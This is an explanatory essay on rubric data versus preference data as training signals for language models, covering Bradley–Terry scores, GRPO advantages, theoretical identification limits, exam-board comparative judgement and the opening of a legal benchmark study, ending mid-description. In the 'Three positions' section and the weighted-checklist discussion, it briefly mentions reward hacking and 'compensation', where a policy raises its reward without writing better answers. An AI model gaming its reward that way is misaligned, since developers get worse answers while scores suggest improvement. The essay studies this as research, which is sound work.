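# Rubric data and preference data for training language models: whether either is a patch on the other

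## What rubric data and preference data are, and what "a patch" would mean

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue almost any passage but can't reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

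A program can supply the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result against an answer key or by running tests. On non-verifiable tasks, such as writing a legal memo, a person or a model standing in for a person has to judge the answers. Developers store these judgements in two main forms. Rubric data consists of prompts with written lists of criteria, often weighted, or of answers with a score on each criterion. Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge prefers, or the judge's ranking of three or more. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these the two dominant forms of supervision for training without verifiable rewards. Researchers and data companies disagree about how the two are related, particularly about whether one only repairs the faults of the other.

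### One prompt, two records

Suppose the prompt asks for a reply to a client whose order will arrive late. An expert writes four weighted criteria, and a judge checks three answers against them.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new delivery date | 3 | met | met | met |
| Gives the true cause of the delay | 2 | met | met | met |
| Apologises | 1 | met | met | not met |
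| Names a person to contact | 1 | met | met | not met |
| Total | 7 | 7/7 | 7/7 | 5/7 |

The table is the rubric record. To make the preference record, an expert reads the three answers side by side and ranks B over A over C. The record contains only this ranking, which gives three pairs: B over A, B over C, and A over C.

The table shows how to improve answer C, which lacks an apology and a contact. The ranking doesn't show this, or even whether B is fit to send. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, similarly notes that a preference alone provides no reasons or feedback, and no grade that would still hold if the other answers changed.

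The ranking contains one fact missing from the table, that B is better than A. Perhaps B opens with the new date and A puts it after two paragraphs of apology. The tie at 7/7 does not mean that the expert has no preference. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) state in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that exactly equal rubric scores do not show that a human evaluator is indifferent. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a similar case from medical question answering, in which two answers each met all seven criteria and earned the full reward, although one contained a unit-conversion error. A judge that compared the two directly picked the same answer whichever came first.

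The weights are also part of the record, because the criteria alone may not determine which answer wins. Pan and colleagues give the example of a question about how to get to campus. One answer offers two options with their costs, and the other makes a single short recommendation. The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one permissible set of weights and loses by the same margin under another.

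### From a record to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. With a rubric the usual number is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets, which is the formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answers A and B get a reward of 1, and answer C gets 5/7, or about 0.71. A policy produces answers faster than humans can check them against the criteria, so a model judge (a language model instructed to score or compare answers) checks them instead. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria and weights at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria.

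Preferences take a longer route, through the Bradley–Terry model. This assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 73 experts out of 100 chose B over A, the fitted gap would be about 1. The single ranking in the example can't determine a gap, because B beat A every time the two were compared, so the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. The size of a gap therefore depends on how consistently judges choose, which need not match how much better the winning answer is. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every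 score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the scale has no zero or pass mark.

Developers usually train a reward model, typically a language model itself, to produce scores that satisfy the formula over many thousands of comparisons, rather than fitting a separate score to each answer. The reward model then scores new answers one at a time, so its output looks like an absolute score even though it was trained on comparative judgements.

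Either number can feed the same training algorithm. Gunjal and colleagues used a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt (16 in their experiments), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. With rubric rewards for A, B and C, the average is about 0.90, so A and B are each about 0.10 above it and C is about 0.19 below. Training then pushes the policy away from C and equally towards A and B. Once the policy has improved enough that every answer in the group resembles A or B, all the rewards are equal and the rubric provides no further training signal on that prompt, whatever the expert thinks of A.

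### Two choices that often travel together

Rubric data and preference data, as most people use the terms, differ in two ways. The first is whether the judge applies explicit criteria or gives a holistic verdict, an overall judgement not built up from parts. The second is whether the judgement is absolute, about a single answer, or comparative, about how answers compare with each other. These choices are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

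| | Absolute judgement | Comparative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit criteria** | Scoring one answer on each criterion; the weighted-share reward | Comparing two answers criterion by criterion, or overall with a rubric in view |
| **Holistic verdict** | A rating from 1 to 5; a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A pairwise choice or a ranking; most training data for reward models |

Rubric data in the ordinary sense is in the top left and preference data is in the bottom right. Testing one against the other therefore changes two things at once, and we cannot tell from the result alone whether the criteria or the comparison made the difference.

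The other two cells have plenty of examples. *Open Rubric System* (2026) generates criteria for each pair of answers and compares the answers on them, and *MatrixReward* (2026) lists several more methods that run tournaments between answers under a rubric. Some practices are harder to classify, such as the single rating that Gunjal and colleagues ask for with the rubric in view, which has explicit instructions but a holistic output. The answer format also doesn't show whether the data is a rating or a comparison. Lambert notes that a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" records a comparison, even though it yields a single integer as a rating does.

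Some evidence suggests that the two choices matter separately. *WebDevJudge* (2025) had models judge web pages in all four ways. Comparison beat single-answer grading throughout. A rubric clearly helped when the judge saw one page at a time, but when it saw two, a rubric and a plain rating scale did about equally well. So the value of writing criteria down may depend on whether the judge is also comparing. *CriterAlign* (2026), which tested predictions of which of two pieces of code people prefer, also suggests that comparison helps. Scoring each piece separately against criteria and comparing the totals gave at best 49.6% accuracy, while a judge that compared the pair on each criterion reached 61.8%. The two figures come from different rubric methods, though, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of comparison.

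In the holistic row, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) kept the judge fixed and changed only the format. In 3,662 pairs, the judge scored the two answers separately out of 100 and gave them the same score, although one was better by a reference standard. When asked to compare the two directly, the judge picked the better one 78.5% of the time. The judge used no rubric, so ties like the one between A and B are partly a fault of absolute scoring in general.

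### How both came into use

Yang and colleagues trace the idea that people compare better than they measure to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that raters tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for turning such comparisons into scores. Education researchers later studied comparisons and rubrics side by side, and knew the weaknesses of each long before language models existed. Rubrics suffer from halo effects, where a marker's overall impression influences the mark on each criterion, and they miss qualities that their writers did not foresee. Comparisons are hard to audit once they are merged into a ranking.

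Language-model training used comparisons before rubrics. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank answers and trained a reward model on the rankings. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the pages of guidance these people had on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. So the preferences had criteria behind them, but the stored data contained only the order of the answers.

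Developers first used written criteria in the reward for safety training. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that safety rules change often, and each change can force a developer to collect preferences again. Methods such as Constitutional AI avoided this by giving a model the rules directly and having it judge by them. Meanwhile, rubrics written for individual prompts were increasingly used to test models, notably in medicine, and in 2025 Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics as a training reward.

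### Three positions

Three accounts present rubrics as a repair for preference data. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models trained on preferences rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, need large volumes of comparisons, and are opaque. Scale AI's own account of that work, *Rubrics as Rewards*, describes people moving up from labelling preferences to designing the criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) goes further, arguing that training a black-box reward model on preference pairs inherently invites reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its reward without writing better answers.

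*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) states the complaint most exactly. A holistic comparison of two answers depends on the gap between them on any one criterion, scaled by that criterion's weight, plus a second term for the gaps on everything else. The second term can strengthen, cancel or reverse the first, and the learner receives only the final verdict, so it cannot tell which criterion produced it. The proposed remedy is to compare answers on one criterion at a time, which drops the holistic verdict but keeps the comparison. Much of this camp likewise objects to holistic judgement rather than to comparison. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) criticises holistic scoring as opaque, inconsistent and unable to feed back into improvement, but those criticisms would apply equally to a holistic rating of a single answer. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*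 (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) defines preference data as ordinal rankings and finds a roadblock in using such data to optimise outcomes, which is an objection to the right-hand column of the table.

Other work uses comparisons to repair rubrics. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rubric fixed before training is open to reward hacking and misses requirements that emerge only as the policy changes, so it uses comparisons between answers to find more criteria. *ConRub-Med* uses comparisons more narrowly, only when all eight answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward. It forms four pairs, has a judge compare each pair in both orders, and gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser if the two verdicts agree. In the client example, the method would do nothing while C was in the group, because C's 5/7 breaks the tie. A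 comparison could put B ahead of A only if every answer in the group scored 7/7. Both methods rely mainly on the rubric and use comparisons where it fails, so the comparisons are a patch in quite a literal sense.

Fewer people explicitly argue that the two are distinct, and those who do present it as practical advice. In the talk *JudgmentBench* (2026), published by the data company Snorkel AI, Russell Yang, first author of the study of the same name, places tasks on a spectrum from science to art and advises developers to choose "the type of human data, rubric or preference" accordingly. In AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), Thais Castello Branco, founder of the data company Taste Labs, recommends combining, within a single task, automatic checks for explicit constraints with human judgement for taste and context. She warns that two people may prefer different designs without either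 being wrong. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) only calls rubric-based reward models complementary to holistic ones. None of these sources rules out one type of data eventually replacing the other. Yang hopes to use comparisons to build rubrics that faithfully reproduce experts' preferences, and if that worked fully, his two types of data would seem much less distinct.

### Three tests

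One kind of data is a patch on the other if its only use is to fix a defect that a better version of the other data would not have. It is complementary if it would still be useful alongside that better version. Three tests help distinguish the two cases.

One is conversion, which means computing one record from the other without loss. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that pairwise labels can be derived from rubric labels by comparing totals, while a pairwise label does not reveal which criteria an answer met. The second claim is right, but the first holds only for preferences that the rubric implies. From the table above, one can compute that A and B each beat C and that A and B tie, but not that the expert chose B over A. Xie and colleagues report 96% agreement between a human and a model on 50 pairs. However,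 they derived the human's preferences from the human's criterion marks and picked only pairs on which the model's totals differed, so their audit could not have caught a case like A and B.

The next test is whether people answer differently when asked in the two formats. If the same expert, given the same answers, put them in the same order both ways apart from noise, the choice of format would be mostly a matter of cost. The test has to use the same expert for both formats, because what looks like a difference between formats can be largely a difference between people. Pan and colleagues looked at comparisons whose raters had given both criterion scores and an overall preference, and applied a rule that picks a winner only when one answer is better on some criterion and worse on none. With each rater's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of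 2,707 cases. With the average of other raters' scores, it did so in 28.8%. The 0.6% may overstate how well rubric scores match preferences, however, since the rule picks no winner when criteria conflict, and a halo effect could have pulled the raters' criterion scores into line with their overall view. Two existing datasets permit a proper test. *JudgmentBench* collected both kinds of judgement from one pool of lawyers, and OpenAI's CoVal project collected rated criteria and rankings from the same participants.

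The last test is redundancy, meaning whether improving one kind of data removes the gain from adding the other. If we add a fifth criterion to the client rubric, "opens with the new date", A and B no longer tie. The ranking then adds nothing for these three answers, so it was a patch on the rubric. But "patch" fits less well if the next hundred prompts need a hundred more criteria, each of which someone could write only after seeing the preference it explains. This test requires rubrics that are as good as anyone can make them. An audience member at Yang's talk asked whether his rubrics had simply not been good enough. Yang replied that experts had written them, and that a full answer would require comparing optimal rubrics with preference data, which he left to future work.

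## Theory: what each kind of record can and cannot express

Each kind of record omits some information about how people want a policy to behave. Information is missing if two people who disagree about how the policy should behave would leave identical records. No training method can satisfy both of them, however much data of that kind they supply, because it receives the same input from each. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. More careful labelling can't fix it, so the missing information has to come from another source.

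### Rankings have no zero and no common scale

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Scores of 9, 8 and 6 for three good client replies therefore fit a set of comparisons exactly as well as scores of 2, 1 and −1 for three unacceptable ones.

A developer who wants the model to decline when it has no acceptable answer therefore needs something besides comparisons. The missing zero point matters less for choosing between policies, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer on a prompt changes every policy's average reward by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two sets of rewards rank all policies identically if and only if multiplying one set by a single positive number and adding a constant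 for each prompt gives the other.

The constants can take any value, but the multiplier has to be the same for every prompt, and rankings don't provide a common multiplier. In Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof, two models differ on two prompts, one medical and one about style. The first model is better on the medical prompt and the second is better on the style prompt. One developer cares more about the medical prompt and so prefers the first model, while another cares more about style and prefers the second. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical. A method that receives only those comparisons must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

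The proof assumes that people compare single answers. If the two developers compared whole models, one comparison would tell the developers apart, but Whitfill and Slocum note that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two models. The problem therefore comes from ranking answers one prompt at a time, and would not affect every kind of comparison.

### A strategy that wins most comparisons and is worse

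Suppose a policy can give a safe answer that is always worth 5, or a risky answer that is worth 6 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest. It can't tell in advance which prompts are which. A judge who compares single answers without error picks the risky answer 60% of the time, even though it averages only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

If the failures are worth 4 instead of 0, the risky strategy averages 5.2 and becomes the better choice, but every comparison comes out as it did before. The comparisons alone therefore can't determine which policy is right.

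Zhao and colleagues show how large such losses can become. In their model of training, the language model acquires a fixed set of m strategies, which they call circuits, during pretraining, and further training only teaches it which strategy to use on which prompt. The language model can't treat every prompt individually, because it has far fewer internal representations than there are possible prompts. They assume ideal preference data, with a judge that compares any two strategies on any prompt without error, as often as the training method requires.

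The theorem covers every pretrained model of this kind and every method of learning from preferences. For each combination, there is some assignment of values to answers under which the best policy the model could have reached is better than the one it does reach by a factor of at least order √m. This holds even if all values lie between 0 and 1 and the values of the m strategies add up to 1 on each prompt.

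The proof fixes the method's policy first and chooses the values afterwards. It uses 100 strategies and splits the prompts into 10 groups, for example at random, so that no way the model can sort the prompts separates the groups much. Prompts in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, prompts in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. The method produces a policy from these rankings. On any set of prompts that the policy treats alike, it must use at least one of the ten strategies ranked first no more than a tenth of the time.

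The same rankings are compatible with values that make that neglected strategy the most valuable one. In the group that ranks it first, it is worth nearly 1 and every other strategy nearly 0. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. Because these values leave the rankings unchanged, the method could not have accounted for them. Its policy has an average value of about 0.02 per prompt, whereas always using the neglected strategy would average about 0.11. With m strategies and √m groups, the ratio between these two averages grows in proportion to √m.

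The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a bad assignment of values exists but does not show how often real tasks resemble it. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning tasks do. A model that backtracks, stopping to check and revise its work, follows a safe strategy that wastes effort on most problems but prevents errors on a few. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they chose two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both under the InstructGPT labelling instructions and under a short request for the better response.

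None of those verdicts is necessarily a mistake, since both answers were correct and the direct one was shorter. But the experiment left out the problems on which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it measures only the disadvantage of the safe strategy. A rubric with a single criterion for a correct final answer would have given both answers the same score in all 50 pairs, and each wrong answer that backtracking corrected would have raised the average score over all problems.

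### Whether noisy choices supply the missing strengths

Real judges are inconsistent, and defenders of preference data can reply that the inconsistency is informative. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the values above as scores. The judge picks a risky success over the safe answer 73% of the time, because the gap in scores is 1, and picks a risky failure less than 1% of the time, because the gap is 5. Overall, the risky strategy wins only about 44% of comparisons. Fitting the formula recovers both gaps and leads to the right policy. A perfectly consistent judge would leave a less useful record, because the judge would make the same choices whether a gap was 1 or 5.

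The reply is mathematically correct. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn strength of preference, restates the classical result that comparisons determine all the scores up to a shared constant if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. But the scores are useful here only if they are also values, which requires an assumption about how people choose. Zhao and colleagues consider judges who pick an answer worth u over one worth v with probability u / (u + v). This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the value as the score. Values of 6 and 3 on one prompt produce the same two-to-one odds as values of 0.06 and 0.03 on another, so the choices carry no information about which prompt matters more. Under this kind of noise, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to m.

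In Whitfill and Slocum's simpler example, nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the formula assigns the two improvements similar importance. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate a rate. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that a judge's choices depend on the value of an answer, how closely the judge attended to it, and default habits such as liking familiar formats. Choice data can't distinguish these influences without further assumptions.

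Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, collecting over 25,000 prices. The prices clustered more tightly around the centre than Bradley–Terry implies. Rewards learned from prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices. That test favours the method trained on prices, and the labellers did not pay the amounts they stated, but the result is evidence against the idea that ordinary choices already contain the same information.

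A price for replacing one answer with another is still a comparative judgement, but it also records how much better one answer is. Labellers estimated that giving a price takes 6–10% more time per item. Cruder additions may also be enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, 6 against 5 then becomes a tie and 5 against 0 doesn't, so the safe strategy wins every comparison that isn't a tie. They also cite a result from voting theory that a number of direct value judgements proportional to the square of log m keeps the loss within a constant factor. Flags on especially poor answers could serve as such judgements.

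### Rubric points are not utilities either

The theorem contrasts rankings with true values, and rubric scores shouldn't be treated as true values. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes how designers assign rubric weights, or developers learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among criteria or adjust them during training. Even equally weighted criteria can affect the reward unequally. A judge that gives graded scores may separate good from bad answers widely on one criterion and narrowly on another, so that meeting the first raises the reward more.

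Like a ranking, a standard rubric reward does not record how much one prompt matters relative to another. The usual formula divides by the total weight, so a perfect reply to the client and a perfect answer about a drug dose both earn 1. If Whitfill and Slocum's two developers wrote matching rubrics for each prompt, their rubric records would be identical even if they disagreed about which prompts matter.

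Within that limit, rubric scores record roughly how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a rubric gives the risky strategy 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and gives the safe answer 0.8. The risky strategy succeeds 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6 and the safe answer is preferred. Any scoring leads to the same choice if, relative to the safe answer, a failure loses more than one and a half times what a success gains. Rubric points can therefore improve on a bare ranking without being accurate utilities, as long as they are right about which differences are large.

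### What a weighted checklist leaves out

The client rubric has four yes-or-no criteria, which allow 16 patterns of verdicts, but its weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 produce only eight different totals. Ties are therefore common well below full marks. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that a reward based on points can't separate answers with equal totals, even when their verdicts differ, and proposes a statistical reward that separates some of them. *ConRub-Med* gives an example from its own scoring, which awards +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. An answer with two correct points and one false claim averages 1/3, the same as one with one correct point and two omissions.

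Rubrics can break ties as well as cause them, depending on how fine the scoring is. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds rubric scores to a reward for the final result. The rubric scores distinguished between attempts in 32–42% of the groups where every attempt had earned the same result. The effect was strongest where all attempts had failed, because some had followed more promising searches than others.

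Finer scoring doesn't help with a quality that nobody wrote down. If one expert prefers B to A because it opens with the new date, and another prefers A because it opens with the apology, both would still fill in the client table identically, with 7/7 for each answer. A single ranking from each would show that they disagree. No training method could recover that disagreement from the table, just as none could recover from rankings how much two developers care about medicine and style. Rezaei and colleagues accordingly treat the true reward as a function of hidden criteria, all of which a developer would have to elicit to model the reward optimally.

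Adding up the points causes a further loss, even when the criteria are complete. A client reply that omits the new delivery date but meets every other criterion earns 4/7, and one that gives only the date earns 3/7, though the client might much prefer the second. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for the way a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that the sum also ignores dependencies among criteria.

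*Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) notes that a weighted sum assumes additive preference independence. Roughly, this means that the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on which others the answer meets. Suppose a reply helps the client if it gives either a named contact person or a general helpline, but causes confusion if it gives both. Each criterion needs a positive weight for one contact to score higher than none, but then the reply with both scores highest, so no choice of weights ranks the replies correctly.

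People who score by criteria seem to combine them in ways that a sum can't match. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 4 on presentation, soundness and contribution, and given an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion went with about 0.4 more on the overall rating when the other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 more when they were 3 or 4. Kitch and Shah also varied their fitting method from fully flexible to strictly linear, and the linear version predicted unseen ratings worst.

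Developers can keep the criteria and change how the scores are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. Developers can also add a criterion for a combination, such as "gives exactly one contact". With enough of these, a sum can represent any scoring of the 16 patterns in the client rubric. But 20 criteria produce over a million patterns, so in practice developers need to know which combinations matter. They can add missing interactions to a rubric one at a time, and comparisons are one way to find them.

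### The client reply through GRPO

A record may also contain information that the training algorithm discards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyses the full GRPO formula, which also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from an answer.

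The rubric rewards for the three client replies average 0.905, with a standard deviation of 0.135. We can turn the ranking into rewards by giving each reply its win share, the fraction of the other replies it beats. These rewards average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.408.

| Answer | Rubric reward | Advantage from rubric | Win share | Advantage from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
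| B | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |

The ranking breaks the rubric's tie. It pushes the policy towards B and leaves A alone, even if A is perfectly good.

The rubric's absolute level does not affect these numbers. Three poor replies with 2, 2 and 0 points out of 7 would receive the same advantages as these replies, which scored 7, 7 and 5. Subtracting the average does not harm the choice of policy, as Whitfill and Slocum's condition implies. Dividing by the standard deviation can harm it, because this rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 0.95 on a trivial prompt yield the same advantages as 1, 1 and 0 on a dangerous one.

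The division can even make exact values behave like preferences. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two the better answer always receives +1 and the worse −1, however far apart their rewards are. Suppose each group contains a safe answer worth 5 and a risky one worth 6 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The risky answer receives +1 on 60% of prompts and −1 on 40%, an average of +0.2, so training favours it even though its average value is only 3.6. Larger groups don't help if all the risky answers to a given prompt succeed or fail together. Without the division, the risky answer's average advantage is −0.7, and training favours the safe answer. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, but *ConRub-Med* and Rezaei and colleagues both use it with their rubric rewards.

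GRPO retains the relative size of gaps in a group of more than two answers. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 give advantages of 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, so the second answer is reinforced about 70% as strongly as the first, whereas win shares would not reinforce it at all. Equal rewards still give no signal, whether the answers are all excellent or all useless.

An answer's win share depends on the other answers in its group. If a reply better than A replaced C, A's share would fall from 0.5 to 0, while its rubric reward would stay at 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that win shares within a group always add up to the same total. The average reward therefore stays at 0.5 however training changes the policy, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the answers are improving.

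### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose an expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match these preferences, a scoring rule would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. No rubric total, Bradley–Terry score, or ranking can represent these preferences, but a list of pairwise choices can record them.

Milder inconsistencies also rule out an exact Bradley–Terry fit. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that, in general, the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle, and that judges who attend unevenly to different comparisons will typically violate this condition. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists intransitivity among the ways preferences over complex answers depart from the axioms behind a single utility score.

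Preference cycles can arise from explicit criteria too. Suppose answer X scores 3, 2 and 1 on three criteria, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. A judge who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Adding up the points instead gives a three-way tie at 6.

Training on win shares is still possible in such cases, but it may never settle. A policy that mostly writes X gets rewarded for switching to Y, then to Z, then back to X. Gao and colleagues prove that pairwise rewards like these can make the GRPO update follow no fixed objective. Other methods treat the comparisons as a game between two policies and look for an equilibrium, which exists even when no set of scores fits the comparisons. In these cases the comparisons contain information that no scoring rubric could express, but only if the cycles reflect real preferences rather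 than lapses of attention.

### How large the losses are

Proofs show that these losses are possible, but their size has to be measured. For ordinal data, Whitfill and Slocum ran a small test with two policies that differed on only three prompts, where they could ask people which policy they preferred overall. Labellers gave choices and prices for each prompt, and the researchers trained on each using a form of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on choices alone favoured the policy people preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and training on prices, which also record how strong preferences are, did so in 90%.

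On the rubric side, Kitch and Shah estimated the effect of replacing each ICLR reviewer's overall rating with the rating that reviewers in general attach to the same criterion scores. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, 16% of decisions would change. Part of that comes from reviewers weighing the criteria differently, and part may come from merits or faults that the three criteria don't cover. The data don't show how much is due to each, because reviewers give their criterion scores and overall rating together on one form. They also don't show whether an expert who scored some answers by rubric and ranked them on another occasion would put them in the same order.

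## Experts judging the same work by rubric and by comparison

Exam boards faced the choice between rubrics and comparisons long before language models existed. *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) reports that exam boards in England typically mark essays analytically, with an examiner giving separate marks for separate aspects of an essay. In comparative judgement, judges instead choose between two essays at a time, and a model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a scale.

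### The case for comparing essays

Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, argued for comparison from inside a Cambridge exam board. In his account, a board has to rank students by overall quality against a constant standard. Marking splits this task into many small judgements, and Pollitt saw no reason to expect their weighted sum to match a sound judgement of the whole. He also thought that marking distorts the exam itself. A large exam may have hundreds of markers, so question writers avoid questions that different markers would score differently, even the ones they most want to ask.

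Examiners could instead grade each essay as a whole against written descriptions of the grades. Pollitt objects, following the psychologist Donald Laming, that people always judge one thing by comparing it with another. An examiner who reads a description of a top-grade essay imagines or remembers an essay that fits it, and different examiners have different essays in mind. As a result, examiners can reliably tell apart only about five grades.

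If examiners mark each essay by comparing it with a private standard, they may as well compare real essays with each other, which removes that standard. Suppose a severe examiner would give two essays 55 and 60, and a lenient one would give them 65 and 70. Their marks are ten points apart, but both prefer the second essay. Comparison removes only differences in severity, so examiners may still choose different essays if one cares most about argument and another about style.

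Pollitt also advised pairing essays of similar quality, because a comparison provides little information when its result is nearly certain. By his figures, a pair in which the better essay wins 60% of the time provides 96% as much information as an even match, but only 36% as much if it wins 90% of the time. Adaptive comparative judgement therefore uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays this way. They reported a reliability of 0.97, meaning that only 3% of the variation in the scores was error, a level that conventional marking rarely matches.

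Much of that figure may come from how the essays are paired. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners, and one that loses by bad luck is paired with other losers. Few later comparisons test whether the two belong close together, so their scores end up too far apart and the essays look easier to distinguish than they are. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment demonstrated this inflation by simulation in 2015, and *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) examined it with real judges. On English essays by 16-year-olds, the adaptive method gave an apparent reliability of 0.97. Judges also compared every essay in a subset with every other, which allowed a correction for the inflation, and the corrected figure was 0.84. Non-adaptive comparison reached 0.72, although its scale correlated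 slightly better with external measures. These reliabilities are usable, but they don't show that comparison is much better than marking.

### What marking provides

A mark scheme gives students reasons for their marks and anyone who hears an appeal something to check. It also helps keep the standard constant, which is part of Pollitt's definition, because comparing this year's essays with each other can't show whether the year group as a whole has improved on earlier ones. A board could include essays from earlier years in the comparisons, but someone would need to have graded those first.

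Comparison may also depend on marking more than it appears to. Whitehouse (2012), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, studied the notes judges made while comparing and found that they mostly described the knowledge in the essays in the language of the mark scheme. The judges had learned these criteria through examiner training, marking and teaching materials. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded that judges should be teaching at the level they are judging. If exam boards stopped marking, later judges might not share the criteria that made comparison work. But Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, noted that marking is little more than two centuries old, and assumed that examiners before then judged work as a whole.

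### A test with lawyers

Reliability measures whether judges agree, but judges can agree and all be wrong. To test accuracy, a study needs a standard of quality that comes from neither rubrics nor comparisons. Yang and colleagues created one for *JudgmentBench*, which they released in May 2026 and later revised. They had a model write legal work at three intended levels of quality, then checked which method ranked the levels in the intended order.

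The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. One task is to write a closing checklist for a share purchase, and another is to identify the weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

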